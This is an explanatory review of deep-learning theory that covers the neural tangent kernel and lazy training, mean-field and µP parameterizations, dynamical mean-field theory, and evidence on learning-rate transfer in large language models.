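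Finally, the test error can be computed. In the usual approximation for noiseless data, a network trained on n examples recovers on average a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of each component of the target function. Here λ is the component's eigenvalue over the whole data distribution, and κ is the number that makes all the fractions add up to n. If four components have eigenvalue 1 and a hundred have eigenvalue 0.01, then with ten examples κ is about 0.144, and the network recovers about 87% of each strong component and 6.5% of each weak one. Simon and colleagues report that calculations of this kind accurately predict the test error of linearized networks, but that the theory often overestimates how much data ordinary networks need.

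### How the theory fared on real networks

The main tests on networks trained from scratch date from 2018 to 2022, and most used CIFAR-10. Chizat and colleagues trained wide convolutional networks in the standard way and compared them with the same architectures made lazy by multiplying their output by ten million. Lazy training reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet.

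These gaps probably exaggerate how much accuracy networks lose when their representations stay fixed. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their training images, even though a linear model with that many weights should be able to fit the data, so they had not finished learning. The kernel's eigenvalues differed so much in size that some components would have taken extremely long to learn. Another method with fixed, random features reached 84.2%.

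Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* by solving the kernel regression directly. They compared the result with finite networks trained at a small learning rate and with the averaged outputs of 64 such networks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

| Architecture | One finite network | 64 networks averaged | Infinite width, all layers trained | Infinite width, last layer only |
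|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| Convolutional, final layer flattened | 56.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional, final layer averaged over the image | 80.3 | 84.1 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

The infinite network performed better in two of the three cases. For fully connected networks, averaging closed the gap, which means that much of the finite network's disadvantage came from the randomness of its initial weights. With the best architecture, the finite network performed better, but its advantage shrank from 3.3 to 1.7 percentage points when Lee and colleagues preprocessed the images to reduce correlations between pixels.

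The last column is the most informative about representations. On this task, training every layer of an infinitely wide network in the lazy limit gave no better accuracy than leaving the hidden layers random and fitting only the last one. Two common training choices, large learning rates and weight decay (which continually pulls the weights towards zero), made even wide networks behave differently from infinite ones.

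Measuring the kernel itself is better than comparing accuracy, because networks with similar accuracy may learn in different ways. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured the kernel while training a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slower, roughly constant speed, even when the learning rate stayed the same.

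They also trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights and continued training. Switching at the very start gave the classic lazy theory. Switching after only three or four epochs reduced the final error at least threefold, and switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as normal training throughout. The linear approximation was inaccurate in the first few epochs even with a very small learning rate, so large steps cannot be the only reason it fails.

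A fixed kernel can therefore describe much of the later training, provided the network has first learned that kernel from data. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models, which also starts from trained weights, is nearly linear too.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly the errors of finite networks and kernels fall as the dataset grows. If error falls as a power of the number of examples, even a slightly larger exponent eventually outweighs any constant advantage. For example, 16 times as much data would cut the error to a quarter with an exponent of 0.5, but only to a half with an exponent of 0.25. In several realistic settings, finite networks had significantly better exponents than either their own initial kernels or the infinite-width ones.

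A kernel that had first learned from a fixed number of examples didn't catch up either. Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel kept evolving through most of training, which fits the slow, steady movement that Fort and colleagues measured. The early burst of learning evidently isn't enough, and a network seems to need to keep adapting its kernel as it gets more data. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) likewise conclude in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit.

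### Looking for features in the trained kernel

If the kernel adapts to the data, a trained network's kernel might reveal what the network has learned. On a set of inputs, each eigenvector of the kernel assigns one number to every input, as a feature does. Lin (2025) tested this idea in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* on networks that were not lazy.

The clearest test used a two-layer network trained to add numbers a and b modulo 29, so that 28 + 3 gives 2. Earlier work showed that such a network represents the numbers as waves, such as cos(2πka/29) for whole numbers k. The 56 leading eigenvectors of the trained kernel almost exactly spanned the waves in a and b, and the next 56 spanned those in a + b and a − b. The overlap was 27.54 out of a possible 28 for the waves in a and 26.53 for those in a + b, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

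Only the second group is evidence of feature learning. The first group already overlapped with the waves in a and b before training because of how the kernel is built. The second group's overlap with the waves in a + b was small at first and grew fastest around when accuracy on unseen sums began to rise suddenly, which is known as grokking.

Lin found a similarly close match in a small transformer trained on the same kind of task. In Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model, the leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the main directions of variation in the model's activations did. In each case, Lin had a list of features to compare the eigenvectors with. It is still unknown whether the method can find features that nobody has thought to look for.

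### Do lazy networks have features after all?

Jacot and colleagues noted that each hidden activation barely moves in a wide network, but that the activations' combined effect on the output is significant. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) build on this in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, arguing that researchers should look for features in the layer as a whole, in the inner products between the hidden vectors of different inputs. According to their proof, these inner products change during training even as the last hidden layer becomes infinitely wide.

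How much a network's representations change during training depends on how one measures the change. One measure is the inner product between the hidden activations for two inputs. In a layer of width n, this is a sum over n hidden units, which is of order n when the activations are of order 1. If each activation moves by about 1/√n, the sum changes only by an amount of order 1. At a width of 10,000 that is about one part in ten thousand, and the fraction goes to zero as the width grows.

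Their experiment is not a clean example of the lazy limit either. In networks with two hidden layers trained on text, the largest change in any single activation rose from 0.096 at a width of 10,000 to 0.138 at 30,000, whereas lazy theory predicts a fall to about 0.055. The change in the whole hidden vector more than doubled, from 4.9 to 10.6, whereas the theory predicts that it should stay about the same. The networks' representations were clearly changing, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when training is lazy.

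A lazy network's hidden activations barely change during training, so it doesn't meet the minimum condition for feature learning. The angle between two concepts' directions depends on ratios of inner products, so in the lazy limit it keeps the value set by the random initial weights. A lazy network can still use its hidden layers collectively to fit complicated functions, as St-Arnaud and colleagues point out.

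## How can a very wide network still change its representations?

Whether a network is lazy depends on how its output is scaled, not only on its width. If the output of a two-layer network of width n is multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/√n, each neuron's weights still change noticeably during training, however large n is. In 2018, several groups worked out the infinite-width limit under this scaling, called the mean-field limit, and later work extended it to deep networks. Researchers can use the resulting theory to calculate how a network's representation kernel changes during training, but so far only for small datasets.

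### The same task under two scalings

The mean-field network is

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢ · x)

Each weight now has a gradient of order 1/n, but the learning rate is n times larger, so each neuron moves at a speed that doesn't depend on the width. The output changes by an amount of order 1 because each of the n neurons contributes about 1/n. Under the lazy scaling, movements of the same size would change the output by about √n, far past the target.

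A linear network with the single input x = 1 shows the difference exactly. Neuron i then has the activation wᵢ, and with a squared-error loss and the correct answer y, gradient flow gives

dwᵢ/dt = (y − f)aᵢ,  daᵢ/dt = (y − f)wᵢ

For every neuron, the sum aᵢ + wᵢ grows by a factor e^s and the difference aᵢ − wᵢ shrinks by the same factor, where s is the error y − f added up over training time. If aᵢ² and wᵢ² each average 1 at the start and aᵢwᵢ averages 0, the output is (e^(2s) − e^(−2s))/2, which reaches y = 1 at s = 0.441. In the lazy network, both equations have an extra factor 1/√n. There, s must reach about 0.5 for the output to reach 1, so aᵢ + wᵢ grows by a factor of about e^(0.5/√n), which is 1.051 at a width of 100.

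| | Lazy, n = 100 | Lazy, n = 10,000 | Mean-field, n = 100 | Mean-field, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Final activation of a neuron that starts at a = w = 1 | 1.051 | 1.005 | 1.554 | 1.554 |
| Mean squared activation at the end (1 at the start) | 1.005 | 1.00005 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

All four networks learn the task perfectly. Under the lazy scaling, the neuron moves a tenth as far in the wider network as in the narrower one, while under the mean-field scaling it moves equally far in both. The mean squared activation, which is the representation kernel for this one input divided by n, grows by 41% in the mean-field network at either width.

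### Training as the motion of a cloud of neurons

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare the neurons to the particles of a gas. Swapping two neurons doesn't affect the output, so the output depends only on the distribution ρ of the neurons' weights. If θᵢ stands for all the weights of neuron i, the average squared error is

constant + (2/n) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

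V is minus the average product of a neuron's output and the correct answer, so it is low for useful neurons. U is the average product of two neurons' outputs, which penalizes neurons for duplicating each other. In the limit of infinite width, each neuron moves downhill on the landscape

Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′)ρ(θ′) dθ′

and, in suitable units of time, the distribution changes according to

∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ∇Ψ)

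This is the equation for a fluid that flows without gaining or losing material. The landscape shifts as the whole population of neurons moves, though no single neuron affects it noticeably.

Mei and colleagues checked the equation on a network of 800 neurons trained to distinguish two kinds of random inputs with the same average but different spreads. No direction in the 40-dimensional input space is special in this task, so only the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors matter. The theory closely predicted the distribution of these lengths across the network throughout training, and it also predicted the loss correctly. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the task is unrealistically simple. Their proof requires small training steps, training examples that are never reused and a width much larger than the number of weights per neuron.

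Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, derived the same limit, along with an equation for how the output changes. Like the equation for df/dt in the lazy theory, this equation contains a kernel, but the kernel changes as the neurons move. With n neurons, the output deviates from the limit by about 1/√n during training.

The loss is a convex function of ρ, so every local minimum is global. Training can still get stuck, because neurons move continuously and can't jump to where they would be useful. Chizat and Bach (2018) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided the initial neurons are diverse enough and the output scales in a regular way with some of the weights. The proof doesn't give a training time or a sufficient width. In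 their small experiments, however, moving neurons did far better than a very large set of fixed neurons with trained output weights.

### Why deep networks need a different rule

According to *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021), if a deep network divides by n at every layer, the inputs to all units beyond the first layer converge to zero before training as n grows. This happens because a sum of n random terms is only of order √n, so dividing it by n leaves almost nothing for the next layer.

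In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) looked for scalings that avoid this. They wrote each weight matrix as n^(−a) times a matrix of trainable numbers, whose initial values have size n^(−b), and set the learning rate proportional to n^(−c). Each layer has its own a and b. In a two-layer network, the lazy scaling has a = 1/2 for the output layer and c = 0, and the mean-field scaling has a = 1 for the output layer and c = −1. Some choices are equivalent, because training is unchanged if a rises by some amount in every layer, b falls by the same amount in every layer, and c falls by twice that amount.

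The right exponents depend on how large sums become. Suppose a hidden unit adds up n activations of order 1, each multiplied by a weight. With random weights, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum grows as √n. The changes that training makes to the weights don't cancel in this way. A gradient step changes the weight from unit j to unit i by −ηgᵢxⱼ, where xⱼ is the activation of unit j and gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input of unit i. For another input with activations x̄ⱼ, this changes the input of unit i by

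−ηgᵢ Σⱼ xⱼx̄ⱼ

The products xⱼx̄ⱼ are mostly positive when the two inputs have similar representations, so their sum grows as n.

At a width of n = 10,000, the random initial weights should be about 1/√n = 0.01 in size, and their updates about 1/n = 0.0001. Each hidden weight changes by only about 1%, yet the updates affect the activations as much as the initial weights do. A network whose individual weights change very little is therefore not necessarily lazy.

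In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) express this rule in terms of the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. They show that features are learned at every width if the spectral norms of both the weights and their updates scale as √(number of outputs/number of inputs). For a square hidden matrix, neither norm should depend on the width. A random matrix with entries of size 1/√n has a spectral norm of about 2, and a rank-one update with entries of size 1/n has a norm of about 1. Comparing the sums of squared entries would be misleading, because at a width of 10,000 the sum is about 10,000 for the initial matrix and 1 for the update.

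### Stable scalings are either lazy or feature-learning

The size of the output weights determines how far the last hidden layer can move. Updates to that layer's activations point along the output weights, the direction that changes the output fastest. Under standard initialization, the output weights in a network of width n have size 1/√n. If each activation changed by order 1 in that direction, the output would change by about n × 1/√n = √n, which grows without limit as the network gets wider. To keep the output change at order 1, each activation can change by at most about 1/√n, which makes the network lazy. If the output weights have size 1/n, the activations can change by order 1 while the output also changes by only order 1.

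Yang and Hu showed that these are the only two possibilities. They defined an exponent r such that the last hidden activations change by about n^(−r) during training:

- If r is negative, the activations grow without limit and training is unstable.
- If r is positive, the activations stop changing in the infinite-width limit, and the output follows a fixed kernel.
- If r is zero, the representations and their kernel change at any width.

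With r = 1/4, for example, the activations' movement shrinks only about threefold as the width grows from 100 to 10,000, but the limit is still lazy. The result applies to stable scalings that allow the output to change. The proof assumes tanh units or a smooth approximation to the ReLU, and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width.

The initial output of any feature-learning network therefore goes to zero as the width grows. Pretraining a network in the lazy limit is also useless if a new classifier then replaces its last layer, because pretraining leaves the representations unchanged. Yang and Hu illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors from text. In the lazy limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, whereas in the feature-learning limit the two groups separated.

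Standard initialization with a learning rate proportional to 1/n also leads to the lazy limit, so making a network wider under these settings eventually suppresses feature learning. Ordinary networks have finite width, so this result doesn't imply that they are lazy.

### The µP rules

Making the output weights smaller is not enough for every layer to learn. In Yang and Hu's example of a linear network with two hidden layers, the first hidden layer still changes by only about 1/n, so they also increased the first layer's updates. The result is the maximal update parameterization (µP), the only stable scaling of this kind in which every layer's updates affect the network as much as possible without making it blow up. For a two-layer network, µP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

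*Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives µP in a form engineers can use directly and extends it to Adam. In the table, d is the number of inputs, and every learning rate is multiplied by the same constant, which has to be tuned.

| Layer | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/d | n | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |

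The usual defaults are a variance of 1/n for the output weights and learning rates that don't depend on the width.

The Adam column follows from the number of terms each unit adds up. Adam rescales the gradients so that each weight changes by roughly the learning rate. Units in later hidden layers and the output layer add up n correlated terms, so their weights should change by about 1/n. A unit in the first hidden layer adds up d terms, and d stays the same as the network gets wider, so its weights can change by order 1.

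Plain gradient descent doesn't rescale the gradients, so each layer's learning rate has to compensate for the size of its gradients. The gradient of an output weight is of order 1, because it is proportional to a hidden activation. The gradient of an input or hidden weight is of order 1/n, because the signal passes back through output weights of that size. The updates have the right size when the learning rate is 1/n for the output layer, 1 for the hidden layers and n for the input layer.

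For example, if an engineer using Adam widens a network from 256 to 4,096 units, a factor of 16, µP divides the learning rates of the hidden and output layers by 16 and leaves the input layer's unchanged. It also divides the typical size of the initial weights by 4 in the hidden layers and by 16 in the output layer. Transformers also compare pairs of vectors by their inner product. µP divides this product by the vectors' dimension instead of the square root of that dimension, because training makes the vectors correlated.

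The best learning rate should then converge to a fixed value as the network gets wider, because the whole training process approaches a limit. This is why engineers can reuse a narrow network's settings on a wider one, a practice called hyperparameter transfer.

### Equations for a kernel that changes

µP ensures that a feature-learning limit exists, but it doesn't specify which representations the network learns. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derived equations for these representations with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics. It replaces a large number of interacting units with one typical unit, whose surroundings are the average behaviour of all the others.

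They describe each layer by two kernels. The first, Φ, is the representation kernel divided by the width, extended to compare one input's representation at time t with another's at time s. The second, G, does the same for the backward signals, which measure how strongly the output depends on each neuron. Multiplying the two kernels and summing over layers gives the neural tangent kernel, which determines how the output changes.

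In a given layer, the input h to a typical neuron for the network input x is

h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ [Δⱼ(s)Φ(x, xⱼ; t, s) + A(x, xⱼ; t, s)] gⱼ(s) ds

where Φ is the kernel of the layer below. The first term, u, is random and comes from the initial weights. It has a Gaussian distribution whose correlations are given by Φ. The second term adds up the effects of all training examples xⱼ at all earlier times s. An example has a large effect if the network's error Δⱼ on it is large, if its representation is similar to that of x and if the neuron's backward signal gⱼ is strong. A is a correction that arises because the same initial weights carry signals forwards and backwards. A similar equation holds for the backward signals.

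The number γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. It divides the output, so increasing it has the opposite effect to increasing the multiplier α, which made networks lazy in Chizat, Oyallon and Bach's work. At γ₀ = 0 the second term disappears and the kernels stay fixed.

The equations are self-consistent, because the kernels determine how neurons behave and averages over the neurons determine the kernels. A computer can solve them by guessing the kernels, simulating a large sample of typical neurons, recalculating the kernels from the sample and repeating the last two steps until the kernels stop changing. The calculation requires the architecture, γ₀, the correct answers and the inner products between the inputs. It gives the kernels of every layer throughout training, the distribution of activations and the network's outputs, including those for new inputs.

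Deep linear networks can be solved without sampling. For two layers and whitened inputs, the kernel grows only along the direction of the correct answers, from 1 to √(1 + γ₀²y²), where y is the length of the vector of correct answers. With y = 1, the final value is 1.005 for γ₀ = 0.1, 1.414 for γ₀ = 1 (the same as in the mean-field network above), and 10.05 for γ₀ = 10. A single formula also describes how the learning curve changes as γ₀ increases, from the exponential of the lazy theory to the S-shaped curve that Saxe and colleagues found for small initial weights.

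Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the nonlinear equations on a four-layer tanh network trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The predicted kernels matched the measured ones almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above. They also compared the full theory with simpler approximations on a linear network with five hidden layers at γ₀ = 1. The full equations predicted the loss curve accurately, but a fixed kernel, a correction for weak feature learning and a version without terms like A did not.

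### What limits the calculation

The test used only ten images because solving the equations takes a lot of memory and computing time. A typical neuron depends on its entire history, so the calculation has to store a kernel value for every pair of examples at every pair of times. For P examples and T training steps, that is P²T² numbers per kernel, and the computing time grows as P³T³. Ten examples and 100 steps require a million numbers per kernel, while all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 1,000 steps would require 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate that solving the equations takes less computation than training a network only if the network's width is much larger than PT.

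Another problem is that the theory keeps the number of examples and training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity, whereas language models are thousands of units wide and train on trillions of tokens. Bordelon and Pehlevan warn that the theory may break down when the amount of data or training grows along with the width. Their derivation also uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous, although at γ₀ = 1 its result agrees with the infinite-width limit that Yang and Hu derived rigorously.

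### What the limit predicts

Theorists can conclude without solving the equations that the kernels become deterministic. Two wide networks that start from different random weights should have nearly the same kernel at every point in training, with differences of order 1/√n at width n, or very roughly 10% at a width of 100 and 1% at 10,000. The angle between two concepts' directions should then also be nearly the same in both networks. Individual neurons remain unpredictable, because each is a random draw from the distribution that the kernels determine.

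Second, networks of different widths should learn the same kernels and have the same loss curves if they share the same γ₀, data and training settings. Researchers could then train a narrow network to predict what a much wider one will learn, without solving the equations. This should hold only if the networks are wide enough for the random differences to be small, and the theory doesn't give a general formula for that width.

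The theory also predicts what training does to the weight matrices. Bordelon (2026), in *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions*, describes a trained matrix as a random one plus a few rank-one terms, or spikes, from the gradient steps. In the textbook case of a symmetric random matrix whose eigenvalues lie between −2 and 2, an independent spike of strength 2 produces a separate eigenvalue at 2 + 1/2 = 2.5, but a spike weaker than 1 produces none. Something learned weakly could therefore be undetectable from a matrix's eigenvalues. The threshold differs in neural networks because their spikes depend on the random initial weights. Bordelon shows how to calculate the correction.

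### Infinite depth

Depth can go to infinity as well. Transformers and many image classifiers are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input. In *Scaling neural networks*, Pehlevan multiplies each block's output by L^(−α), where L is the number of blocks and α is an exponent unrelated to the output multiplier. At initialization the blocks' outputs are random, so the sum of the scaled outputs is of order √L × L^(−α), which stays finite as the network gets deeper only if α is at least 1/2.

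The two main choices for α are 1/2 and 1. With α = 1/2, the random contributions still matter at infinite depth. The network as a whole can learn features, but each block may be lazy internally, responding almost linearly to changes in its own weights. Pehlevan finds that α has to be 1 for each block to learn nonlinearly too. The random contributions then add up to only about 1/√L and disappear at infinite depth, while the changes from training can line up across blocks and add up to order 1.

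## Do the predictions about width hold in large language models?

Engineers can reuse a narrow language model's best learning rate on a much wider model, as the infinite-width theory predicts. Narrow and wide networks also learn similar representations early in training, but these representations later diverge, and they do so sooner on harder tasks. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the learning rate transfers largely for reasons other than those in the original derivation of µP.

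### Tuning a small model to train a large one

*Tensor Programs V* reported the first large test in 2022, on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The researchers reduced the width to 256, which left about 40 million weights. They tried random settings on this small model and copied the best ones to the large model. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks as the original 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3.

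The comparison is imperfect because the rerun used a different kind of attention by mistake and lower numerical precision. A smaller experiment on German–English translation was better controlled. The same compute allowed either 5 settings to be tried on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation quality score was 35.33 when settings were transferred from the narrower model and 35.00 when they were tuned on the full model. Training diverged when the settings were copied without using µP.

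Learning rates have since transferred to larger models. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the best learning rate for a model with 0.24 billion weights was also the best at 0.7, 2.27 and 8.02 billion, whereas under standard scaling the best value shifted. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have used µP for models with at least 13 billion weights. But µP corrects only for model size. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer training runs need a smaller peak learning rate, so it adds a separate rule based on the cube root of the training length.

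### Do narrow and wide networks learn the same representations?

The infinite-width theory also predicts that sufficiently wide networks have the same outputs and representation kernels throughout training. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) by training µP networks of many widths, mostly without repeating data. They used the widest network as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one.

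The width at which the loss curves came together depended on the task. It was about 128 for CIFAR-5m (a set of five million small images), about 512 for four passes through ImageNet, and about 4,000 for transformers trained on one pass through the text collection Wikitext-103. These widths are realistic, since all of them are smaller than the 12,288 of the largest version of GPT-3.

Networks of different widths also gave similar outputs for the same test inputs, and their representation kernels and attention patterns became more alike as width increased. In the image networks, the distribution of activations across neurons was Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian after it, but it was nearly the same at every width. This is good evidence for the mean-field description of a layer as a population of neurons.

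On ImageNet and on text, however, narrower networks fell behind wider ones as training went on. Part of the gap came from their random initial weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks removed that part. But even the average of many narrow networks did worse than one wide network, so narrow networks must also differ systematically from wide ones.

Vyas and colleagues traced this difference to the neural tangent kernel. In lazy networks learning a simple function, the kernel's eigenvalues hardly depended on width. But in narrower networks, more of the target function lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and networks learn those parts of the function slowly. The kernels of the trained CIFAR-5m networks showed a similar, weaker pattern.

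### Why the best learning rate settles before the network does

The best learning rate stops changing at much smaller widths than the loss does, which *Tensor Programs V* called a theoretical puzzle. Transferring the learning rate from a small model to a large one is useful only because the large model learns things the small one does not, since otherwise there would be no reason to train it.

Learning-rate transfer confirms a prediction about the size of updates, not about which features a network learns. The µP rules come from counting how many terms each unit adds up, so they are the same for any text or images. Two networks can also change their representations by the same amount but learn different things. In the experiment with shuffled labels, an image classifier reorganized its representations about as thoroughly as it did with true labels.

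Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, measured the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction, under µP and the lazy scaling. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. In µP networks, the sharpness rose to nearly the same level at every width and stayed there, so the same learning rate was close to this limit in all of them. Under the lazy scaling, the sharpness fell as width increased, and the best learning rate didn't transfer across widths.

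Other quantities diverged between networks of different widths even under µP. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap in loss between narrower networks and one of width 4,096 grew faster than training time raised to the power 0.6. The gap in the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel grew roughly as the square of training time, so doubling the training time roughly quadrupled the gap. A learning rate can therefore transfer perfectly between networks even as their kernels diverge.

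Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) explain this in more detail in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*. Near its minimum, the loss is approximately a quadratic function of the learning rate, so an error b in the learning rate raises the loss by about b². They proved that tuning a narrow model eventually beats tuning the wide one directly only if b² shrinks faster with width than the gap in loss between finite-width and infinite-width networks. For example, if that gap and b both shrink as 1/√n, where n is the width, making the network 16 times wider cuts the gap to a quarter and the extra loss from the error in the learning rate to a sixteenth.

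They then trained four-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048. The best learning rate at width 128 was essentially the best at every width, although the loss kept improving with width n, roughly as 1/√n. To find out why, they split each update to a weight matrix into directions and ranked these by how much they changed the loss. The top 60 directions in each matrix accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, but their contribution hardly depended on the learning rate near its best value. The top directions therefore determine the best learning rate, while the rest provide most of the benefit of width. In a separate experiment with images, the top directions mainly helped with easy examples and the rest with hard ones.

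This evidence is qualitative, and µP doesn't guarantee that training will divide up this way. When Ghosh and colleagues used the Muon optimizer, the improvement was spread over more directions, and the learning rate that was best at width 128 was no longer best for wide models. In an artificial task with a two-layer network, the best learning rate was stable up to width 8,192 and then shifted abruptly.

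### Weight decay takes over from µP

µP assumes that updates line up with the activations they act on, so that an update changes a layer's output more than random weights of the same size would, by a factor that grows as √n. At a width of 2,048, this factor should be on the order of 45.

μP, a method for scaling learning rates with width, assumes that a layer's inputs align more strongly with its weight updates than with its weights, by a factor that grows with width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this factor while training LLaMA-style language models with up to a billion weights on 20 billion tokens. It depended on width as expected at the start of training, but soon fell to about 1 at every width.

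The likely cause is batch size. The µP derivation considers an update from a single example similar to the current input, whereas a real update averages over a whole batch, here 1,048,576 tokens. If the tokens are unrelated, each of the others affects a given token about √n times more weakly than that token affects itself, where n is the width. But there are so many that their random contributions add up to about √(B/n) times the token's effect on itself, where B is the number of tokens, or about 23 times at a width of 2,048. For any one token, the update therefore looks mostly random, and its effect grows with width no faster than that of random weights. The assumption holds early in training because the tokens' gradients are strongly correlated then.

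Once the factor no longer depends on width, weights should change by the same fraction per step in every network. Weight decay can ensure this. With AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. The weights eventually reach a size at which decay balances the growth from updates, and each step then changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ).

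Suppose an engineer makes a model 16 times wider and µP divides the learning rate η by 16. If the weight decay λ stays the same, the fractional change per step eventually becomes four times smaller, as µP prescribes, but the learning rate transferred poorly. If the engineer also multiplies λ by 16, the fractional change eventually returns to its value in the narrow model. The learning rate transferred well in this case, even though it departs from what µP prescribes. Engineers had already found that µP works best with this second method, called independent weight decay. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) similarly argues that the quantity to transfer is an effective learning rate that depends on both η and λ.

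Kosson and colleagues argue that µP mainly makes early updates smaller, much like warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. They could largely replace µP with an exponential warmup, although µP was slightly more stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup didn't work as well.

These results support µP's goal, which is for the representations in each layer to change by about the same fraction at every width, but not its rule for achieving that goal. Training with independent weight decay met the goal, and the learning rate transferred across widths when it was met.

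A layer's activations can change by the right amount even when its own updates are too small, because earlier layers are also learning. Chickering and colleagues studied grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their weights. The original µP passed the usual test that activations change by the right amount, but the best learning rate still shifted when they varied how many heads shared weights. They therefore recommend checking the weight matrices directly.

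### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, looked for the part of µP that matters most. They trained GPT-style models from 128 to 2,048 wide, with up to about a billion weights, for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. With AdamW, µP differs from standard scaling in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations of these differences. In the table, n is the width and d is the dimension of the vectors that attention compares.

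| Setting | Standard | µP | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embedding layer | 1/n | 1 | Using µP's value in standard scaling nearly matches full µP; using the standard value in µP brings back instability |
| Variance of initial output weights | 1/n | 1/n² | Negligible, apart from some instability in narrow µP models with the standard value |
| Learning rate of normalization layers | 1/n | 1 | µP's value makes standard scaling less stable; the standard value makes little difference in µP |
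| Divisor in attention | √d | d | Changing it alone, in either direction, makes wide models more sensitive to errors in the learning rate |

The embedding layer, which stores one vector for each token, is a transformer's input layer, so µP keeps its learning rate the same at every width. Standard scaling uses a single learning rate for all layers, which has to fall in inverse proportion to width to keep the hidden layers stable. The embedding layer's learning rate then falls by a factor of 16 from width 128 to 2,048. *Tensor Programs V* had already warned that very wide models would hardly learn their word embeddings under this scaling.

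Under standard scaling, the best learning rate also settled as width increased, and the projected loss for very wide models was only slightly worse than under µP. But training was unstable near the best learning rate, so a smooth formula for the loss fitted the results about three times worse than under µP. The embedding layer mattered most early in training. Slowing its learning early in a µP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, and speeding it up early in a standard run removed the instability.

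Kalra and Barkeshli doubt that weight decay is central to transfer, since their most stable models transferred well without it. The two studies agree more than this suggests. Kosson and colleagues used a simplified µP that leaves the initialization and attention unchanged and lowers the learning rate only in the hidden and output layers, which is close to standard scaling with a higher learning rate in the embedding layer. They also expected some transfer without weight decay, because the weights then keep growing until the relative size of the updates no longer depends on the learning rate. The studies still disagree about how much weight decay adds. Kalra and Barkeshli trained each configuration only once, on one dataset.

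### Are finite networks approximations of infinite ones?

Many theorists assume that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation of an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates the continuous atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It implies that finite size saves computation and data but usually makes the network worse. The hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that could not be achieved any other way.

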